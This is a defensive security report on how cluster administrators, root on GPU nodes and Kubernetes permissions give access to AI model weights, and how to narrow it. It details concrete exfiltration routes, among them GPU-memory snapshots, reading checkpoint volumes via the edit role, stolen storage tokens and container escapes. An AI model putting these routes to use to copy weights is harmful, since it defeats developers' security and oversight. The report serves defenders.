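# Cluster administrators and root on GPU nodes: who can read model weights, and how to narrow that access

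## What cluster administrators do and where copies of the weights sit

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces. The largest models have a trillion or more, and anyone with a full copy can run the model on their own hardware, outside the developer's monitoring and safeguards. RAND (2024), the American policy research institute, singled out the weights for protection for this reason. Training takes enormous amounts of money, data and computing power, while a thief with the finished weights needs only enough computing power to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture, some of which they may be able to infer from the weights.

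Large models are stored and run on GPU clusters, which are groups of servers with many graphics processors (GPUs), fast networks between them and shared storage. Cluster administrators keep these servers running by replacing broken hardware, updating software and restarting jobs that have stopped. They seldom need to look at model weights to do this, and usually aren't authorized to. But the access rights needed to repair a server tend to also let administrators read what is on it, so more people can often copy a model than are authorized to.

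### Nodes, containers and orchestrators

A *node* is one server in the cluster, typically with eight GPUs. Nodes almost always run Linux, which does not restrict the account named *root*. Root can open any file on the machine, stop any program, replace the operating system and, in several ways, read the memory of other people's programs.

Most programs on a node run in *containers*. A container is a set of ordinary Linux processes. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives these processes a private view of files and the network and limits the resources they can use. This keeps containers apart from each other but does not hide them from root on the node.

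Clusters with hundreds of machines use an *orchestrator*, software that decides which job runs on which node and starts the containers. Kubernetes and Slurm are the two that matter here.

Kubernetes is an open-source system that groups containers into *pods*. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as one or more containers that always run together on the same node and share storage and a network address. The *control plane* is the set of programs that manage the whole cluster. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* lists its parts: an API server that receives every request, a database (etcd) that stores the cluster's state, a scheduler that picks a node for each new pod, and controllers that react to events, for instance by creating a replacement when a node dies. On each node, an agent called the *kubelet* makes sure that the pods the control plane has assigned there are running.

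The kubelet normally runs as root. In September, Kubernetes (2026) moved to beta a mode that runs the kubelet and its companion programs under an ordinary account, citing a series of bugs that could let attackers gain root on the node. One of these bugs, from 2024, was in the kubelet itself. Existing clusters don't use the new mode until somebody sets it up, so for now it is safest to assume that the kubelet has root's powers.

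Scientific supercomputers usually run Slurm to schedule and manage jobs, and many AI clusters do too. The *Overview* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, describes a central manager, slurmctld, and a background program on every node, slurmd. It compares slurmd to a remote shell that waits for work, runs it, reports back and waits again. Users submit jobs from a separate login node. According to SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide*, slurmctld should run under an ordinary service account, but slurmd must run as root because it starts and manages other users' jobs.

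In both systems, a person sends a request to a central program, and a process with root's powers carries it out on some node. Someone with few limits on what they can request may have much of root's power without logging in as root.

### The ordinary work

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster software company Lablup, gives an unusually full account of what cluster staff spend their time on. It reports figures from a cluster of 63 nodes and 504 GPUs on which the company Upstage trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, in the second half of 2025. The cluster used Lablup's own orchestrator instead of Kubernetes or Slurm, but the hardware would have failed in the same ways under either.

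Lablup counted 17 failures over 55 days, about one every three days. A contained memory error required only restarting the job. A fault on the links between GPUs required resetting the GPU, and a GPU that had lost its connection to the server required rebooting the whole node. Staff replaced one GPU after its server stopped recognizing it. Failures are more frequent on larger clusters. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, nearly eight a day.

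Slow nodes were in some ways more trouble than dead ones, because training across many nodes runs only as fast as the slowest one, and a slow node may raise no error. Operators found these nodes by noticing that one run was slower than another, then kept them out of the main job by running small jobs on them. Three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions.

Administrators also deal with jobs that will not start. The main job needed sixty nodes at once, and with three spares a small mishap could block it. After one hardware replacement, nobody renewed the GPU licences, and restarts failed for hours. Automatic retries restored training in only 4 of 12 series of attempts, and one series failed thirty times in a row. Most of the failures came from software or network faults that a restart could not fix, so people had to investigate. On another occasion, training took more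 than eight hours to begin. Staff from several companies cut that to under eight minutes by comparing measurements from the application, the network and the storage.

A GPU driver runs partly inside the Linux kernel, so to update it an administrator drains the node (lets its jobs finish and keeps new ones away), installs the new driver as root and usually reboots. Setting quotas requires less power over the machines. In Slurm, administrators group nodes into partitions, which act as queues with limits on job size, running time and permitted users. They change these settings with scontrol and manage the database of users and accounts with sacctmgr.

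Software does a growing share of this work. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 1,700 to 2,100 accelerators where automatic checks found and isolated faulty nodes before jobs could be assigned to them, and automatic workflows returned repaired nodes to service, leaving operators with much less to do. This helps protect the weights because fewer people need to log in, but the repair service needs the rights those people had, and an attacker who takes over the service gains those rights.

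### One set of weights, many copies

The example cluster in this report trains and serves a model of 1 trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, so the weights take up 2 TB. The developer trains the model on 128 nodes and serves it to users from other nodes, each with eight 288 GB GPUs. A serving node therefore has 2.3 TB of GPU memory, enough to hold the whole model and leave about 300 GB for the requests in progress. If the training nodes failed at the rate Lablup recorded, a person or an automated system would have to repair one roughly every day and a half.

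The master copy sits in an object store or a shared file system that many nodes can reach. When a serving node starts, it fetches the weights from there, and it often keeps them on a local disk so that the next start is quicker. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) describes one such system, ServerlessLLM, which keeps checkpoints in several layers of storage on each server. Every server has its own copy. (A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights, often with the extra data that training needs to resume.)

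*InstantInfer* (2026) describes the usual loading process, in which the serving program reads the weights from disk into host memory (the server's ordinary memory) one block at a time and copies each block to the GPUs. Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory, called the *page cache*, so the weights can stay there after loading. Lablup saw the same effect carry over from one job to the next. After some restarts, the training program read more data than had arrived over the network, because part of it was still in memory from the previous session. A job's weights may therefore remain on the machine after the job ends.

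Clearing that cache between jobs may slow the next startup very little. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) measured how long vLLM, a widely used serving program, took to start with ten models. Starts from a warm cache were 1.04 times as fast as starts from fast local disks, because loading the weights took only 7 to 10 percent of the total time. The slowdown would presumably be larger for a 2 TB model that has to be loaded over a network.

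Training spreads the weights across more nodes. In the example cluster, each of the 128 nodes holds about 15.6 GB of weights, or 2 GB per GPU, if we simplify by assuming an even split. Lablup's cluster instead divided its model over groups of ten nodes and ran six groups in parallel, so each group held a complete copy of the weights.

| Place | Training side of the example cluster | One serving node |
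|---|---|---|
| Object store or shared file system | Full checkpoints, the latest and older ones | Reads the full 2 TB from here |
| Local disk | Often nothing | Up to the full 2 TB |
| Host memory | The node's share, in a buffer for saving; leftovers in the page cache | Up to the full 2 TB, if memory is large enough |
| GPU memory | About 15.6 GB per node | The full 2 TB |

For most of the run, each node in Lablup's cluster saved its share of a checkpoint about every two and a quarter hours, copying it from GPU memory to a buffer in host memory and then to shared storage. One checkpoint was roughly 1.3 TB, nearly 13 bytes per parameter, because it included the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights. At that ratio, a checkpoint in the example cluster would be about 13 TB, though a thief who only wanted to run the model could discard most of it. Lablup's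 shared storage grew by about 510 TB in the 55 days, mostly from accumulated checkpoints, which is enough space for nearly 400 of them.

A training node's administrator may be able to reach more than the 15.6 GB on the node, because the node is also connected to the storage that holds the whole model. Root on the node can use that connection unless something on the storage side prevents it.

RAND thinks the size of frontier models helps defenders, because terabytes are hard to copy unnoticed. That is more true at the edge of the cluster than inside it. Lablup recorded 4 to 10 GiB per second arriving at each node's storage network card. At that speed, one node reads 2 TB in three to eight minutes, and the traffic looks like any other job starting up. Copying the same amount over an outbound line of 1 gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours.

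Some copies of the weights are kept outside the cluster. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, though she expected the practice to fade.

### Authorized access, effective access and tiers

*Authorized access* is what an organization has decided a person may do. *Effective access* is what the person can obtain by using their rights in any combination, whether or not anyone approved it. A researcher who evaluates the model may have both. A technician with root on a serving node has effective access to 2 TB of weights but may not be on any list of people authorized to access them.

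Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) write in *C8s* that weights on someone else's servers are usually protected by contracts, certifications and access policies, yet a Kubernetes administrator with credentials, or an attacker with root on one node, can read data from memory or take the weights from storage. Their company, Confidential.ai, develops a technical remedy, so they have an interest in the problem looking serious. That interest hardly affects this claim, because Linux gives root these powers by design.

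The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens; others found such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests giving researchers a narrow software interface that lets them use the weights without being able to copy them. This is sensible, but it restricts only the people who use the interface. If a developer cuts its authorized list to twenty but leaves forty administrators with root on the nodes that run the interface, the number of people who could copy the weights is closer to sixty.

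Outside companies can add to the list. Five organizations ran Lablup's cluster together: a cloud operator, the model's developer, and the suppliers of the orchestrator, the GPUs and the storage. Anyone auditing such a cluster would have to ask each of them which of its staff and programs have root, and where.

Security teams often handle this by sorting identities (the accounts of people and software) into *privilege tiers* according to the worst damage an attacker could do by taking one over. The *highest tier* is the small group whose compromise would give away the most protected asset, and its members face the strictest controls, such as separate work machines or a second person's approval for sensitive steps. The scheme depends on the rule that nothing in a lower tier may control anything in a higher one. If a help-desk account can reset the password of a highest-tier administrator, that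 account is also in the highest tier, regardless of its owner's position in the organization. Applied strictly, the rule would put many cluster staff in the highest tier, and people disagree about whether that is wise.

### RAND's five security levels

How tightly to restrict access to the weights depends on whom the developer wants to keep out. RAND's 2024 framework, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

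| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try every target indiscriminately |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

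RAND offers the levels as a rough benchmark and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about those for higher levels. SL5 was not yet achievable when RAND published the levels.

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for cluster administrators, because SL3 adds insiders to the threat model. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. SL3 also covers outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials or taken over an employee's machine, so it addresses the honest administrator with a compromised laptop as well as the dishonest one. SL4 adds confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep a program's memory unreadable even to the administrator of the machine it runs on.

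AI companies do not publish where they stand on this scale. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that some were well behind. Her guess is a year and a half old, but if it was right, most of these companies had only just begun to defend their weights against the people who run their clusters.

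## What root on a GPU node can read

Linux protects data mainly by checking which user a program runs as. Every file and process has an owner, and an ordinary user who tries to open another user's file or inspect another user's process gets an error. The kernel traditionally skips all these checks for root, as the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* explains.

Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's powers into *capabilities*, of which there are now about forty. An administrator can give a program one or two and withhold the rest, so an attacker who takes over that program gains less than full root. Root normally holds all of them, and some are enough on their own to expose model weights.

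| Capability | What it permits | What it means for weights |
|---|---|---|
| CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH | Reading any file, whatever its permissions | Weight files on local disks are readable |
| CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Reading the memory of other processes | So are weights and keys that a program has loaded |
| CAP_SETUID | Acting as any user | Storage that relies on user IDs offers little protection |
| CAP_SYS_MODULE | Loading code into the kernel | The holder can remove any restriction the kernel enforces |
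| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Mounting file systems, and a great deal else | The holder can attach storage and enter other containers |
| CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL | Turning off the kernel's audit log | The node may keep no record of what happened |

A monitoring agent that holds CAP_SYS_PTRACE under its own account can read the memory of a serving program without being root. A list of who can reach the weights therefore has to include programs with these capabilities as well as people who can log in as root. Root can also switch off auditing or edit the logs, as the last row of the table shows, so in an investigation a log that stays on the node is weak evidence of what root did there.

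Linux has optional restrictions that apply even to root. SELinux enforces a central policy on what each program may access, and the kernel's lockdown mode blocks unsigned kernel code. Both prevent some of the ways root could read model weights, but a node's administrators can usually change or remove these restrictions by editing its configuration and rebooting it.

### Host memory and local disks

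When a serving program loads a model, the weights pass through host memory, and sometimes they stay there. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang can move weights off the GPU into buffers in host memory while the program is idle. NVIDIA reports that these buffers took up more than 120 GiB for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Root can read them like any other process's memory, even if the program runs in a container.

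Weights left in the page cache are not easy to erase. Unmounting the file system releases the cached pages, but by default the kernel doesn't erase them until another program needs the memory.

Root can read weights on a local disk despite file permissions and ordinary disk encryption. Disk encryption protects a drive that is stolen or returned to the manufacturer, but on a running node the kernel decrypts the data for any program allowed to read it, and root is allowed to read everything. Deleted weights can also remain on the disk until something overwrites them.

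A developer can do better by encrypting the weight files themselves and giving the key only to the serving program. Someone who copies the disk then can't read the weights. But the program must hold the key, and later the decrypted weights, in memory that root can read. The encryption is still worth having because it protects the weights from anyone who can reach the storage but doesn't have root on a serving node.

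### Shared storage and the credentials of jobs

Many clusters share files over NFS, the standard Linux protocol for network storage. In its usual mode, NFS identifies the user by a numeric user ID that the node sends. The server applies the file permissions for that ID without verifying it.

NFS partly guards against root access with *root squashing*, which is on by default. The server treats any request from a node's root account as coming from "nobody", a user with almost no rights. If the checkpoint directory belongs to an account called "training", the server refuses root's request for a checkpoint. But root can become any local user without a password, including "training", and the server can't distinguish the next request from one sent by the real training job. Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, confirms that anyone logged in as root on the client machine can reach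 any file on the share this way.

Root squashing is still useful because it stops a careless command run as root from changing everybody's files, and Red Hat's *File Permissions* advises against ever turning it off. For read-only shares, Red Hat suggests a stricter setting that maps all users to the same unprivileged user. That does little to keep weights secret, though, because this user must be able to read them for jobs to use them.

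NFS can also require proof of identity through Kerberos, a system in which users obtain time-limited tickets from a central server. Root can still switch to the "training" account but has no ticket for it, so the storage server denies access. If a training job is running on the node, however, the job's ticket is there too, and root can use it until it expires. Kerberos thus limits root to the files of users who are active on the node, rather than every user's files. This may make very little difference on a node used only for training.

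Root on a GPU node can read files on a volume attached only to a container, though administrators sometimes assume it can't. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* describes a configuration of its Dynamo Snapshot product in which a privileged program on the node reaches the files through the container that mounts the volume, without mounting the volume itself. Any other program with root's powers on the node could do the same.

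Object stores generally decide what a job can access by checking a token or key it presents, not its Linux user ID. The job has to keep this credential on the node, in a file, in its environment settings or in memory, and root can read all three. A stolen credential can be worse than a stolen file because it may work from another machine, even after the attacker has lost access to the node, and it gives access to everything it covers. A token that can read a whole store of checkpoints exposes every model in it, including ones that never ran on that node. Limiting the token to one model for one hour means a thief can use it to copy only that model, and only within that hour.

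### GPU memory

Root can still read weights once they are on the GPU, because the GPU driver has access to GPU memory and runs in a kernel that root controls. Ordinary Linux tools for inspecting a process can't read that memory, but NVIDIA's driver already includes the code needed to copy it, for legitimate reasons.

The feature exists to save a running program and resume it later, perhaps on another machine. It produces a *process snapshot*, a copy of everything the program has in memory. NVIDIA and Kubernetes call this a checkpoint, but it is different from the checkpoints that a training program writes. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* describes the first version, a utility called cuda-checkpoint. The utility blocks new GPU work by the chosen process, waits for work already submitted to finish, copies the GPU's memory to the host and releases the GPU. An open-source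 program called CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) can then save the process to disk like any other. The application needs no changes and doesn't have to cooperate.

NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing*, the driver's reference manual, adds that the driver can instead make the GPU memory available directly to the program that requested the copy. Having less host memory than GPU memory therefore doesn't make a server safer.

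In *CRIUgpu*, Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025) combined the two steps, so that one snapshot contains both a container's ordinary memory and its GPU memory. Their method supports NVIDIA and AMD hardware and programs that use several GPUs. They tested it on models as large as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and it has been part of CRIU since version 4.0.

Companies use such snapshots because loading a large model is slow. Photoroom's *How we cut GPU cold starts from minutes to seconds* describes loading and warming up a model once, writing the whole process, including its GPU memory, to a shared volume, and starting later copies from that snapshot. In May 2026, NVIDIA released Dynamo Snapshot, an experimental system for Kubernetes clusters. A privileged agent on every node takes the snapshots and writes them to shared storage.

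NVIDIA published the sizes for three models. It also tried a version that stores the weights separately from the rest of the process so they load faster.

| Model | Single snapshot | Separated: rest of the process | Separated: weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.2 GiB | 4.3 GiB | 1.2 GiB |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 GiB | 4.8 GiB | 15 GiB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 129 GiB | 6.7 GiB | 74 GiB |

Qwen3-8B has about 8.2 billion parameters, which take up 15.3 GiB at 2 bytes each. The separated weights file is almost exactly that size, so it is in effect a complete copy of the model, which supported software produced from the contents of GPU memory. Snapshots on shared storage need the same protection as the master copy, and an inventory that covers only the official model store will miss them.

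Dynamo Snapshot couldn't yet do this reliably for the example cluster's model, which needs all eight GPUs of a serving node. NVIDIA's *Dynamo Snapshot-Agent* lists version 1.4.2, from August 2026, as officially supporting only one GPU. NVIDIA describes snapshots across several GPUs on one node as highly experimental and those across several nodes as work in progress. It has also disabled the version with separated weights in normal deployments. These limits give a defender very little protection, because much of the difficulty lies in restoring a program so that it keeps running, and a thief needs only the weights.

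The agent runs in privileged mode and can see all the processes on its node, while the containers it copies need no special rights. Whoever controls the agent's software has root access on every GPU node where it runs.

According to NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0*, several serving programs on a node can now share one set of weights in GPU memory instead of each loading its own. A separate service holds the weights, so they stay in memory when a serving program stops. Before handing such a node to a technician for repairs, an operator would have to stop that service too and check that the GPU memory is clear.

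Monitoring ought to catch a snapshot made with NVIDIA's tools, because the snapshot pauses the program and a serving node would stop answering for a while. But *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites earlier research in which attackers with control of a driver read GPU memory at high speed without interrupting the model. An unexplained pause is worth investigating, but the lack of one doesn't rule out copying.

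Raw GPU memory also gets little protection from its lack of labels showing which number belongs where. Serving programs place weights in large, regular blocks and leave them unchanged while the model runs, and Jain and colleagues argue that this regularity is enough to reconstruct the model. Their defence scrambles the layout. They designed it against attackers outside the serving machine, such as other customers of the same data centre, and say it fails if an attacker controls the host's operating system, as root does.

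A thief with root on a serving node would probably take the weights from the disk or shared storage, which is simpler than reading GPU memory and doesn't disturb the model. GPU memory matters most when the developer has encrypted all the stored copies, because a readable copy remains on the GPU unless special hardware keeps root out.

### Snapshots through the kubelet

Kubernetes has its own built-in snapshot function, which has been on by default since version 1.30. The kubelet accepts requests to save a running container. *KEP-2008*, the design document, gives the purpose as forensics. An investigator who suspects a break-in can copy the container and study the copy elsewhere, and neither the intruder nor the software in the container will detect the copying.

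Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API* warns that a container snapshot typically contains all memory pages of all its processes, so everything that was in memory is now on the local disk, including private data and possibly encryption keys. The software on the node should make the snapshot file readable only by root. If someone moves the file to another machine, its owner there can read all of it.

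Exposed keys may be the more serious risk to the weights. A snapshot of a serving program's ordinary memory might contain the key to the encrypted model files or the token for the object store. A file of a few gigabytes would then be as useful to an attacker as the 2 TB, and copying it out would attract much less notice.

The software installed on the node determines whether the kubelet's snapshot includes GPU memory. KEP-2008 states that snapshots work with AMD GPUs and fail with others, but it was written before CRIU supported NVIDIA GPUs, so operators should test their own nodes.

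At present, only people with privileged access to a node or its kubelet can use this function. Kubernetes' *KEP-5823* (2026) proposes letting ordinary users request snapshots of whole pods through the normal Kubernetes interface, with a first, alpha version planned for Kubernetes 1.37. The proposal acknowledges that this is a different security model, since regular users could trigger a copy of a program's full memory, including secrets, and it recommends handling the resulting files as carefully as passwords and keys. GPUs are outside its scope for now, but GPU support seems a likely next step because one of the proposal's main purposes is to start large language models faster.

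### How much of the model one node gives away

How much root can read depends on what the node does. In the example cluster, one training node holds only part of the model, which is not enough to run it, but a serving node holds everything a thief needs.

| Where the attacker has root | Weights within reach | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training node, model split evenly over all 128 | 15.6 GB in GPU memory | 0.8% |
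| Training node, one complete copy for every 16 nodes | 125 GB in GPU memory | 6% |
| Serving node | 2 TB in GPU memory | 100% |
| Any node with the checkpoint directory mounted | 2 TB of weights on shared storage | 100% |

The second row allows for training several copies of the model in parallel, as on Lablup's cluster.

The 0.8 percent is only what the node holds at one moment. In fully sharded training, a common method, each GPU stores its own share of the model and briefly receives the others' shares, one layer at a time, as it needs them. The entire model passes through every such node during a single training step. An attacker with root on one node might still capture the whole model, but this would take much more skill than copying a file because they would have to interfere with the running program.

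An attacker could also gather the shares from all 128 nodes. That requires root on every node at nearly the same time, because training keeps changing the weights, and shares copied at different moments would come from slightly different versions of the model. This is a real obstacle for an outsider who has broken into one machine, but it may not be one for a cluster administrator, whose job includes using tools that run the same command on every node.

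Root on any training node can read the full model from the mounted checkpoint directory, with the weights in order and labelled, without touching the running job. A training node normally writes its own share of the checkpoint and seldom needs to read another node's, though after a failure the replacement nodes have to load what the old ones saved. Letting every training node read every checkpoint all the time removes the protection that splitting the model across nodes would otherwise provide.

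### What root does not get automatically

Root on one node does not give root on the others or direct access to their memory. NVIDIA's snapshot agents, for example, each work only on their own node. Nodes are less isolated when they share very fast connections. Training programs often use RDMA, which lets one machine read another's memory over the network without involving the other's processor, and some GPUs can reach each other's memory through a shared link. Jain and colleagues list both as possible ways to gain access when operators have not separated the jobs properly.

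Root also can't read a key that never reaches the node. If a key server releases the key for an unreleased model only to the nodes that serve it, root on the other nodes can't decrypt the model's files. On the serving nodes, this protection ends when the key arrives, again unless the hardware blocks root.

Files that the node has never mounted are also out of reach, but only if the storage server would refuse to provide them. Root can mount new file systems, so if the server's settings allow the node to attach a checkpoint directory, root can attach it with one command. Root can just as easily read from an object store that accepts requests from any machine on the cluster's network. The restriction has to be on the storage side, where root on the node can't change it.

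An attacker who controls a node can extend this initial access by altering the node's login software and waiting for an administrator to sign in. If the administrator uses a password or key that also works on other machines, the attacker may soon control those machines too.

### Container escape

People who were never given root can sometimes get it. Researchers and engineers routinely run their own containers on GPU nodes, which are supposed to limit what they can do. A *container escape* is a flaw that lets a program inside a container break out and act on the node itself, often as root.

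One such flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the GPUs and is installed on many AI servers. While a container starts, the toolkit runs small helper programs on the node as root. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that a malicious container could take control of one of these helpers. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that this gave full root on the node and that the container's build file needed only three lines. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Wiz reported it to NVIDIA at a hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security notice on 15 July. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw.

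The attacker only needed to get a prepared container to run on the node, either as a legitimate user of the cluster or by tricking one into using a bad image. Neither route required reaching the node from the internet. Wiz was most worried about cloud services that put several customers on the same machine, where one customer could read the others' models. An AI developer's own cluster has a similar problem if it runs experimental jobs on nodes that also hold valuable weights or can mount them.

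Suppose forty administrators have root on the nodes, and three hundred researchers may run containers of their own choosing there. While the toolkit has an unpatched flaw of this kind, closer to 340 people could read the weights, although an audit that looks only at assigned roles will still count forty.

Wiz had already disclosed a similar escape in the same toolkit in 2024. Another serious flaw followed in July 2026, rated 8.5 in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*. It affects versions up to 1.19.0 and could let a low-privileged attacker run code and gain more privileges. It is harder to exploit because it depends on precise timing, but Red Hat offers no workaround that meets its standards, so operators have to install version 1.19.1. After three such flaws in about two years, it would be unwise to assume that no more will follow.

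Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and that operators should add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so root inside it isn't root on the node. Virtual machine isolation fails less often than container isolation, but it can still fail. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a Linux flaw that exposed the host's memory to a virtual machine in live systems at Vercel, a web hosting company, though complete takeover of the host worked only in laboratory tests.

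A more recent case involved GPUs. NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, disclosed a break-in on 6 December 2026. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that an attacker used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to reach a container, and that malicious code was later found on some hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. Some customers' virtual servers had also contacted outside addresses. According to TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, a Chinese news report, the first attempt came on 29 November, and the company had not confirmed any leak of personal data. NHN Cloud hasn't identified the driver version or the flaw, so other operators can't yet check whether their own nodes are exposed.

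## How Kubernetes permissions lead to the weights

An attacker can often get root on a Kubernetes node with ordinary permissions, without a flaw like the ones Wiz found. This works because the kubelet, which normally has root privileges, starts pods for anyone allowed to request them.

Most clusters use *role-based access control* (RBAC) to decide who may request what. A role lists permitted actions, called verbs (such as get, create and delete), and the kinds of object they apply to. A binding gives the role to a person, a group or a *service account*, an identity for software. The binding covers either the whole cluster or one *namespace*, a section of the cluster that usually belongs to one team or project.

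Kubernetes' *Authorization* states that RBAC has no deny rules, so an organization can't grant a broad role and then exclude the weights from it. Once RBAC has allowed a request, *admission control* can still reject it because of its contents. For example, RBAC may allow a user to create pods in a namespace, but admission control can reject any pod that would have root's powers over the node.

### Cluster-admin

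The built-in role *cluster-admin* permits every action on every object. It effectively gives its holder root on every node where they can place a pod, which normally includes all the GPU nodes. The holder can start a *privileged* pod, which Linux hardly restricts, or a pod that mounts the node's disk. They can also open a shell in a running container. On a serving node, that shell may be enough to steal the weights, because the serving program must be able to read them and any key that decrypts them.

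Reaching every node takes little more effort than reaching one. A Kubernetes object called a *DaemonSet* runs a copy of a pod on each node, and administrators use it to install monitoring and storage software. An attacker with a stolen cluster-admin account could use one to collect the shares of a split model from all 128 training nodes at nearly the same time.

Operators often reserve GPU nodes with *taints*, which keep a pod off a node unless the pod declares that it tolerates them. Taints keep stray jobs away but don't stop anyone with cluster-admin, who can add the declaration to a pod or remove the taint.

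An admission policy that refuses all privileged pods looks more promising, provided that privileged users can't delete it. Nothing could prevent them from doing so when all such policies were objects in the cluster (Kubernetes, 2026). Version 1.36 introduced policies that the API server reads from files on its own disk, and the feature reached beta in version 1.37 in August. These file-based policies can also protect the ordinary ones from changes.

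File-based policies can restrict a cluster-admin who works only through the API. They fail if that person can edit the files, perhaps through a pod that mounts a control-plane machine's disk, so the policies must forbid that as well. They also don't apply to requests sent directly to a kubelet, which bypass admission control.

Operators can also place an *authorization webhook* ahead of RBAC. This is an outside service that approves or denies requests, including ones that cluster-admin would permit. It receives the user's name, the verb, the kind of object and the namespace, which is enough to keep cluster-admins out of the serving namespace. It doesn't receive the pod's settings, so it couldn't distinguish a privileged pod from a harmless one in other namespaces.

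### The system:masters group

Members of the group *system:masters* have the same powers as a cluster-admin, but an organization can't remove these powers by changing RBAC. Tenable's *4.1.6 Avoid use of system:masters group* explains that the group's unrestricted access is hard-coded in the API server, so it remains even after someone deletes every binding that mentions the group. Members' requests also bypass authorization webhooks.

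Both kinds of administrator can read the same weights, but the difference between them matters most when a credential is stolen. If the credential belongs to a cluster-admin, the security team can delete the binding to remove its permissions. A stolen certificate for system:masters keeps working until it expires because Kubernetes has no way to revoke client certificates, according to Aqua Security's *kubernetes authorization*. To cut off access sooner, the team would have to replace the authority that signed the certificate and then reissue every other certificate that depends on that authority.

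Many administrators may have held such a certificate without choosing to. Kubeadm, a standard tool for setting up clusters, used to create an administrator's file, admin.conf, whose certificate belonged to system:masters. According to *when is admin not admin* (2024), kubeadm now creates two files. The certificate in admin.conf belongs to an ordinary group whose rights an operator can remove, and only super-admin.conf still belongs to system:masters. Copies of the old admin.conf may survive on laptops and in backups, so an auditor should check the group inside each certificate rather than rely on the file's name.

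### Lesser permissions that lead to the same place

A person assigned far fewer permissions than a cluster-admin can still gain access to the weights. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists permissions that let their holders gain further rights. The table applies that list to model weights.

| Permission | What it reaches | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Create pods, or objects that create pods | Volumes, secrets and service accounts in the namespace; the node too, if the pod may be privileged | Keeping weights, keys and powerful service accounts in other namespaces; strict pod rules to protect the node |
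| Create persistent volumes | A node's own disk | Reserving the permission for storage software and trusted operators |
| Read secrets (get, list or watch) | Storage tokens, decryption keys and other credentials | Keeping credentials for the weights out of Kubernetes secrets |
| Issue service account tokens | Everything those accounts may do | Limiting the permission to named, weak accounts |
| Request and approve client certificates | Other users' identities, including system components | Separating the two permissions; rejecting requests for privileged names and groups |
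| Use *escalate* or *bind* on roles | Rights the holder doesn't have | Granting *escalate* to nobody; limiting *bind* to named, weak roles |
| Use *impersonate* | Everything the impersonated users may do | Limiting it to named users who can't reach the weights |
| Edit admission webhooks | The contents of objects as users submit them, and the settings of new pods | File-based policies that forbid the change |
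| Relabel namespaces | Looser pod rules, and GPUs already in use | Reserving label changes for cluster operators |
| Use nodes/proxy, even with only *get* | Commands in any container on the node | Narrower kubelet permissions; a firewall around the kubelet's port |

Permission to create pods is probably the most common of these permissions, because people need it to run their work on the cluster. The built-in *edit* role includes it. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* states that holders can read secrets in their namespace and run pods as any service account there. A researcher with *edit* in the training namespace can start an ordinary pod, attach the checkpoint volume and read the weights, without root or any privileged setting.

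*Restricted*, the strictest of Kubernetes' ready-made rules for pods (the Pod Security Standards), does not stop this researcher. It protects the node by rejecting dangerous pod settings, but it still allows pods to mount ordinary volumes. To protect the checkpoints, the operator has to keep them in a namespace where the researcher can't create pods. The Kubernetes documentation advises treating any boundary within a namespace as weak.

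Persistent volumes are another way around the pod rules. A *persistent volume* is a piece of storage that an administrator or a storage program makes available to pods, and one type points to a folder on the node's disk. A user who may create volumes can create one of this type, claim it in the usual way, and use it in a pod to access the node's files. A rule that inspects only the pod won't detect this, because the node's folder appears in the volume's definition. Most users don't need permission to create volumes, only to claim ones that somebody else has created.

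*Secrets* are Kubernetes objects that hold passwords, tokens and keys. Anyone with permission to list secrets can read their contents, not only their names. The built-in *view* role excludes secrets because a service account's credentials would let a reader act as that account. A custom "read-only" role that permits reading every kind of object includes access to secrets.

RBAC normally stops people from granting rights they don't have. A user who can't read secrets across the cluster can't write a role that permits it or bind themselves to an existing role that does. The *escalate* verb removes the restriction on writing roles, and *bind* removes the restriction on binding them. An operator can limit *bind* to particular roles, so a team leader could grant *edit* in the team's namespace but not *cluster-admin*.

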